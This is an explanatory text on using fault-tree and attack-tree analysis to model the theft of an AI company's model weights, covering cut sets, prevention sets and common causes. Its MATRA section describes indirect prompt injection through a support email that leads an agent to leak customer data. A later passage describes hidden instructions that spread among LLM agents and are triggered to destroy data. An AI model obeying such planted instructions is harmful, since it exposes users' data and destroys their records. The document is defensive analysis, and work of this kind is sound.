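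Some thefts involve more than one attacker. An employee might take a backup drive and sell it to a foreign intelligence service that can breach the key-storage device. If the employee and the service are in separate branches, neither branch contains the whole theft. A misplaced copy is also hard to place because it has no attacker. Paul's method considers attackers last, after the system's states, the types of asset, the points of entry and the threats. Fernhill can do something similar by drawing one tree and then noting beside each basic event which attackers could cause it.

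Attack methods can also be divided by the stage of an intrusion. The best-known model of this kind is Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which puts an attacker's aims in a fixed order. Stages are useful for planning detection because they show defenders how many chances they have to notice an intruder. But dividing the top of a fault tree by stage can result in a tree that includes thefts that could not happen.

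Suppose Fernhill starts with an AND gate over two stages, "someone gets access to the weights" and "someone gets a copy out". The first stage includes the export with two approvals, hostile code and the two ways of getting the backup key. The second includes a failed outbound limit and a stolen backup medium. The formula is now (ab + c + a + k)(d + e). If an attacker has code running on the research cluster and has stolen a backup drive, while everything else is secure, then c and e are true and this formula gives "true", meaning the theft succeeds. But the outbound limit still keeps the readable copy inside, and the attacker has no key to the drive, so the original formula correctly gives "false".

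An analyst who thinks of theft as a network intrusion can just as easily make the opposite mistake, treating "data gets past the outbound limit" as a stage that every thief must complete. The backup branch then disappears from the tree, and the limit seems to defend against every theft. Fernhill avoids both mistakes by choosing a place first and only then asking how a thief would reach the weights, read them and carry them out.

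Dividing by place also has a weakness, because a reader who looks at one branch at a time may not realise how much depends on a single event. The account in event a, for example, can be used to get into both the live systems and the backup store. The analysts have to use the same letter wherever the same event appears.

Paul also advises putting AND gates as low in the tree as possible, which Fernhill does only in part. An AND gate makes the branches beneath it depend on each other, so a high one is harder to read. Fernhill could lower the gate in its live branch by writing the failure of the outbound limit once under the export and once under the hostile code. It keeps the higher gate because showing the limit once makes clear that there is only one.

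### Finding basic events in catalogues

RAND's 38 vectors are broad, so an analyst who wants to check a basic event more closely can consult larger catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains two of them. One, ATT&CK, describes how attackers behave in computer systems generally and groups their techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at a particular moment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the section on company networks, as of the version released on 13 October 2026. The other, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

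RAND consulted both but did not adopt their structure, because it wanted to concentrate on weight theft and avoid terminology that would put off readers outside the security industry. RAND's list is therefore the better starting point for Fernhill, and the catalogues are more useful for finding gaps. The analysts can take event c, look up the techniques for running code, and check whether Fernhill's chosen defence would cover each one. Techniques it would cover can go in a note beside the event. If it would miss any, event c needs to be broken down further.

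The entries also help in wording events. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* describes attackers gathering models, datasets and other AI data to take away, which corresponds to getting the weights in readable form. MITRE's *Exfiltration* covers carrying data out and mentions that attackers may limit the size of what they send. If Fernhill's outbound limit applied only to single large transfers, event d could occur without any equipment fault.

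An entry's name can be misleading. In MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to train a separate model to imitate it. RAND calls this distillation and uses "extraction" for something else. Fernhill has put distillation in a separate tree, so an analyst who matched the entries by name would add a route to the main tree that the definition of the top event excludes.

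ATT&CK's tactics can't simply be joined under an AND gate either. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they have no fixed order and may not all occur in one intrusion. Someone who walks out with a backup drive, for instance, may skip most of them. *An ontological lens on attack trees* describes linking a tree's events to ATT&CK techniques as a workaround for the lack of guidance on building trees. But it argues that the events and gates remain ambiguous, that trees still cannot explicitly show things such as assets and vulnerabilities, and that ATT&CK itself has conceptual flaws.

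Attack Flow, a related project run by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, does record how techniques fit together. It describes the sequences of actions that attackers use to reach their goals. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* introduces it with a 2015 remark by John Lambert, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." In July, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) announced that the project can now use ATLAS techniques as well as those in ATT&CK. A flow describes only one of the many courses of events that a fault tree has to cover, but Fernhill could take the flow of a real intrusion elsewhere and try to trace it through its own tree. If a similar attack would work at Fernhill but has no path in the tree, a branch is missing.

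The catalogues change quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. A tree built from the January release may lack newer techniques by the summer. Large trees are also laborious to draw and update. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, consider it infeasible to build large combined attack and fault trees for realistic systems by hand, and generate them partly with software.

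### MATRA, a procedure for AI agents

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for building attack trees for AI agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The analyst first identifies the assets to protect by drawing a diagram of how data moves through the system and where it crosses a trust boundary. The system's owner then rates the harm that would result if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the analyst uses these ratings to choose the top events.

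To build the tree, the analyst breaks the top event into objectives, chooses techniques for each from published catalogues, and then matches every technique to a specific route through the system. For example, "indirect prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material the model will read, might become "indirect prompt injection through a support email". The attacker has to achieve all the objectives but needs only one route to each.

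Van hamme and colleagues tried the procedure on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a scenario where a software developer uses it to answer customers' emails. In one tree, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal data, and must both manipulate the model and get the data out. The team rated this risk as very high. Cutting off network access for the tool that runs the agent's commands closed one way out, but the agent could still send emails and chat messages, so the rating stayed the same. It fell to moderate only with two further measures, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on links in the agent's messages. The ratings are expert judgements on coarse scales, but the first measure was not enough because the ways out are joined by an OR gate, so the attacker needs only one of them to stay open.

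MATRA's objectives resemble stages, but they cause no difficulty in this tree because a manipulated agent could use any of the ways out. With Heron's live systems and backup store, however, a thief who gets access to one cannot necessarily use the way out of the other. Fernhill would need a separate tree for each, because a single tree could include the impossible theft that combines hostile code with an unreadable drive.

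The procedure also covers harm without an attacker. In another scenario, the developer makes a routine request and the agent issues a faulty database command that corrupts customers' booking records. Fernhill could develop its branch for misplaced copies the same way, starting with the automated tools that can copy Heron's weights.

Van hamme and colleagues have so far demonstrated MATRA on a single agent. They acknowledge that a tree's completeness is limited by the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues, but add that the layers make gaps easier to locate because a new technique belongs under particular objectives. If researchers announced a new way to breach key-storage devices, Fernhill would know to recheck event k and the backup branch above it.

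## Minimal cut sets and prevention sets

Fernhill's formula gives a theft in 36 of the 64 combinations of its six basic events, but most of the 36 include unnecessary events. For example, if an attacker's code is running where the weights are readable and the outbound limit has failed, deceiving the second approver contributes nothing, because the code can already read the weights. Once analysts remove the unnecessary events, four combinations remain, and they can rebuild the whole formula from these four.

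### Exact definitions

Let C be a set of basic events, and suppose that these events occur and no others do. The structure function, written Φ(C), is 1 if the top event then occurs and 0 if it does not. To calculate it, the analyst gives each event in C the value 1 and every other basic event the value 0, and then works up the tree gate by gate. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use this function to define the other terms:

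- A **cut set** is a set C for which Φ(C) = 1.
- A **minimal cut set** is a cut set that stops being one however many of its events we remove. In symbols, Φ(C′) = 0 for every smaller set C′ inside C.
- A fault tree is **coherent** if Φ(C) ≤ Φ(C′) whenever C′ contains all the events in C. In other words, adding events never undoes the top event.

The **order** of a minimal cut set is the number of events in it. In Fernhill's tree, {a, b, c, d} is a cut set, but it is not minimal because c and d together are enough to cause a theft. The set {c, d} is minimal because neither event causes a theft by itself, and its order is 2.

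In a coherent tree, an analyst can check whether a cut set is minimal by removing one event at a time. If no single removal leaves a cut set, no larger removal will either. Every cut set contains a minimal one, so the top event occurs exactly when all the events in at least one minimal cut set occur. A basic event that belongs to no minimal cut set is irrelevant, meaning it never affects whether the top event occurs.

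Any tree built only from AND and OR gates is coherent, but a tree with a NOT gate may not be. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the example of a leaking gas pipe with an isolation valve. If the valve fails to close, the escaping gas can ignite. If it does close, pressure builds behind it, and a faulty relief valve can lead to an explosion elsewhere. The isolation valve's failure is therefore part of one dangerous combination, and its success is part of another. Analysis tools can give different results for such a tree. Jahanian obtained two combinations with ordinary Boolean simplification and three with another common method.

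Fernhill would have the same problem if it added the event "staff respond to an alarm", because that event could turn a successful theft into a failed one. The analysts can keep the tree coherent by instead using the event "staff fail to respond to an alarm in time" and joining it by AND to the thief's other steps.

### Solving the tree from the top down

MOCUS ("method of obtaining cut sets") finds the minimal cut sets by working down from the top event. Fussell and Vesely proposed it in 1972, according to PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a help page for fault tree software. An earlier program tried each event alone, then every pair, then every group of three, which Vesely and colleagues say took far too long on large trees.

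MOCUS starts with a one-row table containing only the top event, then replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, because the thief needs all of them. An OR gate produces a separate copy of the row for each input. When only basic events are left, every row is a cut set.

For Fernhill, let Live and Backup stand for the two branches, Read for getting the weights in readable form, Export for the export with two approvals, and Key for getting the backup key. Each line below shows the whole table after one replacement, with the table's rows side by side.

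| Gate replaced | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Top event | | | |
| Top event (OR) | Live | Backup | | |
| Live (AND) | d, Read | Backup | | |
| Read (OR) | d, Export | c, d | Backup | |
| Export (AND) | a, b, d | c, d | Backup | |
| Backup (AND) | a, b, d | c, d | e, Key | |
| Key (OR) | a, b, d | c, d | a, e | e, k |

The last line gives four ways to steal Heron:

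- {a, b, d}: an attacker controls an administrator's account, a second approver agrees to the export, and the outbound limit fails.
- {c, d}: an attacker's code runs where the weights are readable, and the outbound limit fails.
- {a, e}: an attacker controls an administrator's account, and someone takes a backup medium.
- {e, k}: someone takes a backup medium and breaches the key-storage device.

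MOCUS can produce cut sets that are not minimal if an event appears more than once in the tree, as event a does. The analysts therefore compare the rows and delete any row that contains another. No row here contains another, so all four cut sets are minimal. If the analysts had kept the three undeveloped events in the formula, each would have added a cut set of order 1.

The administrator's account (a) is in two of the four sets, which is easier to see in this list than in the drawing. The overlap matters more if the attacker already has the account on 1 January, which Fernhill's definition of the top event allows. Deleting a from the sets then leaves {b, d}, {c, d}, {e} and {e, k}. The set {e, k} is no longer minimal, because taking a backup medium (e) is now enough by itself.

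Software can also answer such "what if" questions. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a query language for trees that combine attacks, accidental failures and defences. An analyst can mark some events as having occurred, switch off particular defences and ask for the minimal combinations that remain. The paper demonstrates the language on a system that protects the power grid from overload by electric-car chargers and on a cloud service for satellite operators.

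Logically equivalent fault trees have the same minimal cut sets, even if they are drawn differently. Fernhill could write the failure of the outbound limit once under the export and once under the hostile code, and MOCUS would still give the same four sets.

A fault tree drawn with a mistake will often give a different list of minimal cut sets. The version that divided the theft into two stages had the formula (ab + c + a + k)(d + e), whose minimal cut sets are {a, d}, {a, e}, {c, d}, {c, e}, {d, k} and {e, k}. Three of these could not happen. The set {c, e} is the impossible theft from the earlier example, {a, d} has no second approver, and {d, k} has a key but no drive.

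The real route through the second approver is missing from the cut sets, because {a, d} makes the approver look unnecessary. Vesely and colleagues recommend comparing the cut sets with the original tree for this reason. Someone who knows the systems needs to make the comparison, since, as Jahanian points out, the events under a gate lead to the event above it only because the analyst defined it that way.

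### From cut sets to prevention sets

Fernhill's managers also want to know which events they would have to stop. A prevention set is a set of basic events whose prevention blocks every cut set, with no event that could be left out. Prevention sets can therefore differ in size. Reliability texts call them minimal path sets. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for asking questions about fault trees, defines them as the minimal sets of events that guarantee the whole system works as long as the events themselves remain "operational".

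To find the prevention sets, the analysts swap AND and OR throughout the formula. To stop an event above an OR gate, Fernhill has to prevent every input, whereas preventing any one input is enough to stop an event above an AND gate. Vesely and colleagues call the swapped version the dual tree. The original formula,

T = d(ab + c) + e(a + k),

becomes

P = (d + (a + b)c)(e + ak).

Each letter in P means that Fernhill prevents the event, and P is true when the prevented events are enough to rule out a theft. Multiplying out the first bracket gives d + ac + bc, which are three ways to protect the live systems. The second bracket gives two ways to protect the backup store, e and ak. Combining them gives six terms:

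P = de + adk + ace + ack + bce + abck.

One term first appears as aack, but preventing the same event twice adds nothing, so it becomes ack. The last term, abck, is redundant because preventing a, c and k already rules out a theft. Here ack absorbs abck, following the general rule X + XY = X. Fernhill has to keep attackers out of administrators' accounts to protect the backup key, and doing so also stops the export, so it doesn't need to prevent the second approver from agreeing. This leaves five prevention sets.

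| Prevention set | What protects the live systems | What protects the backup store |
|---|---|---|
| {d, e} | The outbound limit holds | Nobody takes a medium |
| {a, d, k} | The outbound limit holds | Nobody gets the key |
| {a, c, e} | No attacker has an account or running code | Nobody takes a medium |
| {b, c, e} | No second approval and no hostile code | Nobody takes a medium |
| {a, c, k} | No attacker has an account or running code | Nobody gets the key |

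With {d, e}, an attacker could control an administrator's account, deceive the second approver, run code on the research cluster and breach the key-storage device, and still not obtain a usable copy by any route in the formula. But this assumes both preventions work perfectly. If the outbound limit failed in that situation, the attacker would have a copy. The shortest set also may not be the cheapest to achieve.

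*Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack* (Youngblood and Le Blanc, 2018) deals with imperfect prevention by requiring at least two prevented events in every cut set. In its example, which has 96 cut sets of three events each, one prevention set that meets this requirement contains 14 events. Fernhill would have to prevent five of its six events. Three of its cut sets have only two events each, so it would have to prevent all the events in those sets (a, c, d, e and k), and could leave only b unprevented. A company that wanted this much protection would probably do better to redesign its systems so that each theft needed more steps.

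Preventing an event also means preventing every way it can happen. In Youngblood and Le Blanc's example, an attacker can corrupt a component either remotely or on site, so a defence that covers only one of these routes does not count as prevention. To prevent event a, Fernhill has to guard against both stolen passwords and bribed administrators.

Every prevention set contains at least one event from each minimal cut set. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. Reiter used hitting sets in 1987 to diagnose faulty devices. He listed sets of components that could not all be working, given the device's observed behavior. Each minimal hitting set for that list was a possible diagnosis.

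*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) applies Reiter's result to security protocols to find the fewest things a protocol has to trust. In one example, Alice proves her identity by signing a random number that Bob has sent her. An attacker can forge the signature with Alice's secret key, or replay an old one if Bob reuses a number. A third attack uses both Alice's and Bob's secret keys, but it is redundant because Alice's key is enough. Bob can therefore rely on the result as long as Alice's key is safe and the number is new, even if his own key has leaked. An analyst who left the third attack on the list might have concluded that Bob's key mattered.

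The relationship also holds in reverse, a result that Mittal and Thakkar credit to Edmonds and Fulkerson and to Isbell. The minimal sets that hit all five of Fernhill's prevention sets are its four minimal cut sets. The analysts can use this to check their algebra, but it won't reveal a mistake in the tree itself.

### When there are too many cut sets

An OR gate adds the numbers of cut sets beneath it, but an AND gate multiplies them. If a theft needs n steps and there are m different ways to complete each one, the tree has mⁿ minimal cut sets. Ten steps with four alternatives each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal cut sets from only 40 basic events. Vesely and colleagues mention a real tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets.

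More detail at the bottom of a tree has the same effect. If Fernhill split each of its six basic events into five methods, {a, b, d} would become 125 cut sets, and the three pairs would become 25 each. The total would rise from four to 200, but none of them would be a new kind of theft. This is another reason to stop breaking an event down when more detail would not affect the choice of defence.

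A tree with many cut sets may have few prevention sets. Fernhill could prevent the ten-step theft by blocking all four ways of completing any one step, so that tree has only ten prevention sets. The reverse can also happen. In an example in *BFL*, two cut sets of two events each, with no event in common, give four prevention sets. A tree with ten separate thefts, each needing four events that no other theft uses, has ten cut sets and more than a million prevention sets.

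Binary decision diagrams deal with large numbers of cut sets by storing the formula more compactly, as a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about basic events that ends in "theft" or "no theft". Fernhill's could begin with whether a has occurred and then whether e has. If both have, there is a theft and the other four events don't matter. Routes that leave the same problem to solve lead to the same box. With the questions in the order a, e, k, d, b, c, Fernhill needs eight boxes instead of a table with 64 lines. The ten-step theft needs only 40 boxes. A poor choice of order can make a diagram much larger.

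To obtain cut sets from the diagram, the analyst follows each route to "theft" and lists the events answered "yes". Of the six such routes in Fernhill's diagram, four give the minimal cut sets. The other two give {a, c, d} and {c, d, e}, which are not minimal because they contain {c, d}. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) describes an algorithm that removes these extras by comparing the yes and no sides of each question. For example, c and d lead to a theft even when a has not occurred, so the algorithm removes them from the side where a has occurred. This relies on the tree being coherent, because in a non-coherent tree the occurrence of a could prevent the theft. A small diagram can represent a million cut sets, but a list of them would still be too long to read.

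Truncation by order discards every cut set with more than a chosen number of events. MOCUS can drop a row as soon as its basic events exceed that number, because a row never loses basic events as the procedure continues. The *Reactor Safety Study*, a large 1975 analysis of US nuclear plants, used only cut sets of one or two events to calculate the effect of independent failures. It examined larger sets separately for shared causes.

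The case for truncation is that large combinations are usually rare. If each component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and failures are independent, the chance that two particular components both fail is one in a million, and the chance that three all fail is one in a billion. This argument is much weaker for theft, because an attacker who needs three events may work to bring about all three.

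Truncation can also give a false prevention set. If Fernhill kept only cut sets of order 2 or less, it would lose {a, b, d}, and the second approver would seem irrelevant. Preventing c and e would then appear to be enough, because they hit the remaining sets {c, d}, {a, e} and {e, k}. But even with the hostile code stopped and the backup drives protected, an attacker with an administrator's account and a deceived approver could still export Heron's weights if the outbound limit failed.

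The order of a cut set can be misleading too. In an example about electric motors, Vesely and colleagues found a cut set with four events, three of them timer failures. If the timers were identical, one fault might well disable all three, so the set would behave more like one of order 2. An analyst who had dropped all cut sets above order 3 would have missed it.

Analysts can also look for prevention sets without first listing every cut set. Mittal and Thakkar use a loop that proposes a set of protections, looks for an attack that still works, and adds that attack to the list that the next proposal must block. Fernhill's analysts could start with no protection and find {c, d}. They might then propose preventing d and find that {a, e} still works. The next proposal could be {d, e}. The analysts check it by supposing that the other four events all occur. No theft results, so {d, e} is a prevention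 set, found after seeing only two of the four cut sets.

To find all the prevention sets, Fernhill would need at most nine checks, one for each minimal cut set and one for each prevention set, assuming the analysts reduce every attack they find to a minimal one. The search can still be slow for large trees. Mittal and Thakkar proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of at most k protections is enough, so no known method is fast in every case.

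### Different terms in security research

Attack trees have their own version of cut sets. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) give the example of someone who wants a free lunch. Their tree shows three ways to get one, including ordering a meal and leaving without paying, which requires both actions. According to Mantel and Probst (2019), Mauw and Oostdijk define a tree's meaning as an "attack suite", the collection of all combinations of basic actions that reach the goal. For Fernhill's tree, the attack suite contains the same four combinations that MOCUS found.

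The two approaches can give different results for other trees. An attack suite counts repeated actions, so an attack that requires bribing two approvers contains "bribe an approver" twice. A fault tree would reduce this to one event unless the analyst gave each approver a separate letter. An attack suite can also include attacks with unnecessary steps. If the analyst ignores repetitions and applies absorption, the attacks that remain are the minimal cut sets.

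A more serious source of confusion is that some security papers use "cut set" for what blocks an attack. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers an attack in which a hidden instruction reaches many AI agents and a later message triggers it, causing them to destroy data. The paper lists eight "minimal cut sets", all of which are prevention sets in fault tree terminology. One contains only the agents' authority to take the harmful action, because removing this authority stops every version of the attack. Another contains two conditions, the broadcast of the trigger and the spread of the attack from one agent to another, because blocking both also stops every version.

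Both uses of "cut set" come from the idea of cutting a connection. Reliability engineers think of a working system as a connection, so a cut set makes the system fail, whereas Matsuoka draws the attacker's routes as connections, so a cut set stops the attack. The word "path" differs in meaning in the same way, because a path set in reliability keeps the system working, while an attack path leads to the harm.

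Someone who confuses the two meanings could draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. A cut set with one event means that the event alone is enough to cause the top event in a fault tree, whereas in Matsuoka's analysis it means that one reliable control is enough to stop the attack. When a paper does not define the term, the reader can check whether the events in a set would cause the harm if they all occurred and nothing else did. Matsuoka's pair would not, because broadcasting the trigger and spreading the attack destroy nothing if the agents have no authority to delete data.

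## When steps share a cause or must happen in order

The number of events in a minimal cut set equals the number of obstacles a thief faces only if the thief has to bring about each event separately. Fernhill's {a, b, d} looks the hardest of its four minimal cut sets to complete, because it needs three events and the other three sets need only two each. If a single event can bring about two of those three events, the thief faces only two obstacles. Reliability engineers call such an event a common cause.

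### Adding the identity system

Fernhill's staff all sign in through one identity system, the software that checks who people are and what they may do. An attacker who controls it can sign in as an administrator, causing event a, and can also sign in as the second approver and approve the export, causing event b. The analysts missed this partly because their wording of event b described the second approver as "deceived or complicit", but here the approver does nothing. They change the wording to "the export gets a second approval that it should not have".

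They also add a basic event, i, for a compromised identity system. The letters a and b now stand for all the other ways those events can happen, such as bribery, so a becomes (a + i) and b becomes (b + i) throughout the formula. The export with two approvals, which used to be ab, is now

(a + i)(b + i) = ab + ai + bi + i = ab + i.

The terms ai and bi drop out by absorption, because i is enough without a or b. The whole formula becomes

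T = d(ab + i + c) + e(a + i + k).

Multiplying it out gives the four original cut sets and two new ones:

- {d, i}: an attacker compromises the identity system, and the outbound limit fails.
- {e, i}: an attacker compromises the identity system, and someone takes a backup medium.

The prevention sets change too. Preventing d and e still blocks every theft in the formula, but the other four prevention sets must now include i. For example, {a, c, k} becomes {a, c, i, k}. If Fernhill had relied on {a, c, k}, its managers would have thought Heron was safe, but an attacker who controlled the identity system could still have exported the weights once the outbound limit failed.

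Fernhill could weaken the link by having the second approver confirm each export on a device that doesn't depend on the identity system. Event i would then no longer cause b, and {d, i} would become {b, d, i}. The set {e, i} would not change, because getting the backup key takes only one account.

### Looking for shared causes

Analysts can look for common causes by asking what the inputs of each AND gate share. OR gates matter less because any one of their inputs is enough to trigger the gate. The table gives an example from Fernhill's tree for each of five things that inputs often share.

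| Shared by the inputs | Events at risk | How one failure could bring about both |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | c and d | A malicious update runs hostile code and disables the outbound limit |
| Administrator | a and d | The account that can export weights can also raise the outbound limit |
| Credential system | a and b | The attacker signs in as both the administrator and the approver |
| Building | e and k | One break-in reaches the backup drives and the key-storage device |
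| Person | a and e | An employee with an administrator's account also looks after the backup drives |

Only the credential system is a problem at Fernhill. The outbound limit has its own supplier and its own administrators, who sign in separately. The key-storage device is in a different building from the backup drives, and nobody with an administrator's account can enter the backup store. If the outbound limit's administrators also signed in through the identity system, i would cause d as well, and {i} would be a cut set by itself.

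Nuclear analysts sort equipment into "common cause component groups". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the members of such a group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Grouping by similarity works well for identical pumps but less well for weight theft. An administrator's account and a colleague's approval have little in common apart from the login system, so an analyst who looked only for similar components would probably miss that shared dependency.

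Software can do part of the search. The fault tree logic BFL, which Soltani and colleagues build on, lets an analyst check whether two parts of a tree are independent or share an event that affects both. But such a check finds only shared events that someone has already drawn in the tree, so it would have found none between a and b in Fernhill's first tree.

### How much a shared cause matters

The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that affect the whole group. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* calls this the most basic common-cause model because it assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international standard IEC 61508 suggests using it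 for safety systems.

Suppose that each of two approvals has a probability p = 0.05 of letting an improper export through. If the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Now suppose that a tenth of each approval's failures come from a shared cause, so β = 0.1. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Each approval also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.045, so the probability that both fail is approximately

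βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.007.

This is almost three times the figure for independent approvals, even though nine-tenths of each approval's failures are still independent. PTC's version of the model omits multiple independent failures, so it would give 0.005. That simplification is more accurate when failures are rarer than they are here.

The model also shows how little a third approval might add:

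| Number of approvals | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | A twentieth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.0048 |
| Three | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |

If approvals fail independently, adding a third reduces the probability that they all fail by a factor of 20. If a tenth of failures are shared, the third approval reduces that probability by only about a quarter, and no number of further approvals can bring it below 0.005. Fernhill would do slightly better by keeping two approvals and halving the share of failures they have in common than by adding a third.

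These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often approvals fail at AI companies or what fraction of the failures have a shared cause. Without an assumption about dependence, we can conclude only that the probability of both approvals failing is between 0 and 0.05.

The beta-factor model also doesn't identify the shared cause, so unlike event i, it gives Fernhill nothing specific to defend. An analyst could use both, but β should then cover only the shared causes missing from the tree. Otherwise, the analyst would count the identity system twice.

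### What an attacker changes

A storm or a worn part affects two components at once only by chance, but attackers look for shared causes. If compromising the identity system takes less work than getting an account and deceiving an approver, a capable attacker will probably choose the identity system. In that case, a value of β estimated from accidental failures could be much too low.

Modern networks can have several such targets. One is the controller in a software-defined network, the central program that sets the rules for traffic. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, call it "a single point of control". An attacker who compromises it can reroute traffic, intercept it or shut down sections of the network. They are writing about mobile networks, but a data centre can have the same weakness. If one controller enforced both Fernhill's outbound limit and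 the barriers around its research cluster, a single compromise could remove both.

Attackers can also try again after a failure. Suppose ten Fernhill employees can act as second approver, and an attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving each of them. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can approach all ten, the chance of deceiving at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% figure for one approver is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an attacker gets past the approval rule.

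This calculation assumes that nobody reports an attempt. If the first employee warns the others through a good reporting system, later attempts to deceive staff are less likely to succeed. *Risk Assessment* calls this kind of relationship negative dependence and distinguishes it from positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Fernhill's approvals are positively dependent because they share an identity system.

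An attacker can also choose when to act. Suppose that Fernhill turns off the outbound limit for one day a year for maintenance. An unrelated, random fault lasting one day has a 1 in 365 chance of falling on that day, but an attacker whose code is already running on the research cluster can wait for it. Multiplying the probabilities of c and d would therefore greatly understate the risk from {c, d}, although the cut set itself is still correct.

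### Order, duration and response

A tree built only from AND and OR gates records whether each event occurs in 2027, but not when it occurs or how long it lasts. Suppose the outbound limit fails in March, Fernhill repairs it in April, and an attacker's code starts running in June. Events c and d have both occurred, so the formula indicates a theft, but the weights could not have left this way.

Careful wording can solve some of these problems. If the limit fails for an hour on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, at most 450 gigabytes can leave. That is too little for the full two-terabyte Heron but more than enough for a 125-gigabyte copy, one-sixteenth the size. Fernhill therefore defines d as "the outbound limit fails for long enough, while someone has the weights in readable form, to let a usable copy out". The formula stays the same, but d no longer covers the March failure.

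Another option is to draw a separate tree for each state of the system. Pekaric and colleagues note that combined attack and fault trees cannot model a system's state, so their software generates a new tree when its components or data flows change. Fernhill could have one tree for normal operation and another for the day the outbound limit is off. In the second tree, d is already true, and the minimal cut sets are {c}, {i}, {a, b}, {a, e} and {e, k}. Hostile code or a compromised identity system is then enough by itself, so Fernhill might stop all work with readable weights that day.

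The order of events matters most when the defender can respond. Suppose Fernhill notices a missing backup drive, encrypts its other backups with a new key and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account afterwards can't get the key to the stolen drive. But if the attacker took over the account and copied the key before stealing the drive, the response comes too late. Both cases contain events a and e, so the formula gives the same result for both.

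A fault tree that ignores the order of steps and the defender's response is usually overcautious, because it includes some thefts that could not happen or that the defender would have stopped. Leaving out a shared cause is more dangerous because the tree then omits thefts that could happen. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for shared causes before working on timing.

### Sequential gates, timed trees and defences

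A sequential AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a particular order. Pekaric and colleagues call it a priority-AND gate, or PAND. They also describe a simultaneous-AND gate, or SAND, whose inputs must occur at the same time. Many papers on attack trees instead use SAND to mean "sequential AND", so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

With sequential gates, Fernhill could replace the theft that combines an administrator's account with a stolen drive by two ordered versions:

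- The attacker gets the key through the account, and then someone takes the drive.
- Someone takes the drive, and then the attacker gets the key through the account because Fernhill has not destroyed it in time.

The second version adds an event, a failed response, that Fernhill can try to prevent. But the number of possible orders grows quickly as events are added. Three events can occur in six orders and five in 120, and someone who knows the systems has to decide which orders would lead to a theft.

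Timed trees also describe how long each event takes. Pekaric and colleagues convert their trees into dynamic fault trees, which can include sequential gates, and use the program Storm to calculate probabilities. Their running example is a drone that could fly into a person because an attacker floods its control system with messages.

This calculation needs a number for every attack step, which the team takes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. The system estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw within a year of its public disclosure, so its scores can't cover a bribed employee or a flaw that only one intelligence agency knows about. The team also assumes exponentially distributed times, so an attacker who has failed for 11 months is no more likely to succeed in the twelfth month than in the first. Real attackers may learn from their failures or wait for a better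 opportunity.

Analysts could describe particular attackers instead, but Pekaric and colleagues chose not to, because experts have to write each profile by hand and an inaccurate one can give a false sense of security. Their method also covers a loss of confidentiality only if it can make the system fail. Heron could keep running normally after a theft, so Fernhill would need to adapt the method.

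Attack-defence trees add the defender's measures to the attacker's steps. With the query language from Soltani and colleagues, an analyst can switch on a defence and check whether it always prevents a given outcome, or whether an attack is enough by itself or also needs an accidental fault. These queries don't require probabilities. The team used none in their power-grid case study and still concluded that large-scale attacks were unlikely without an insider's help, though they had to consult experts to build the tree.

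However, switching a defence on or off does not show when it acts. If Fernhill added "destroy the old key" as a defence that blocks thefts from the backup store, switching it on would appear to stop all of them, even those where the attacker already has the key. It probably makes sense for Fernhill to keep the simpler tree for most purposes and use sequential gates only where a response depends on the order of events.

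### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, addresses common causes by requiring every network connection between two secure sites to pass through at least two encryptors in sequence, from different suppliers. An encryptor is a device that scrambles data before it leaves a site. An attacker who defeats one encryptor still finds the data encrypted by the other.

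Let x mean that an attacker defeats the first encryptor, and y that the attacker defeats the second. The attacker can read the traffic if both are true, written xy. If both devices come from one supplier, a flaw in that supplier's design, s, may defeat both, and the formula becomes (x + s)(y + s) = xy + s. A second device of the same model therefore gives no protection against s. Using two suppliers is meant to remove the one-event cut set s. The draft mentions flaws in firmware (the software built into a device), hardware design, encryption key management and network protocol handling.

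The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers. But two manufacturers might buy the same chip or use the same cryptographic library (ready-made encryption code). A flaw in that shared part would take the place of s in the formula, even though the devices came from different manufacturers.

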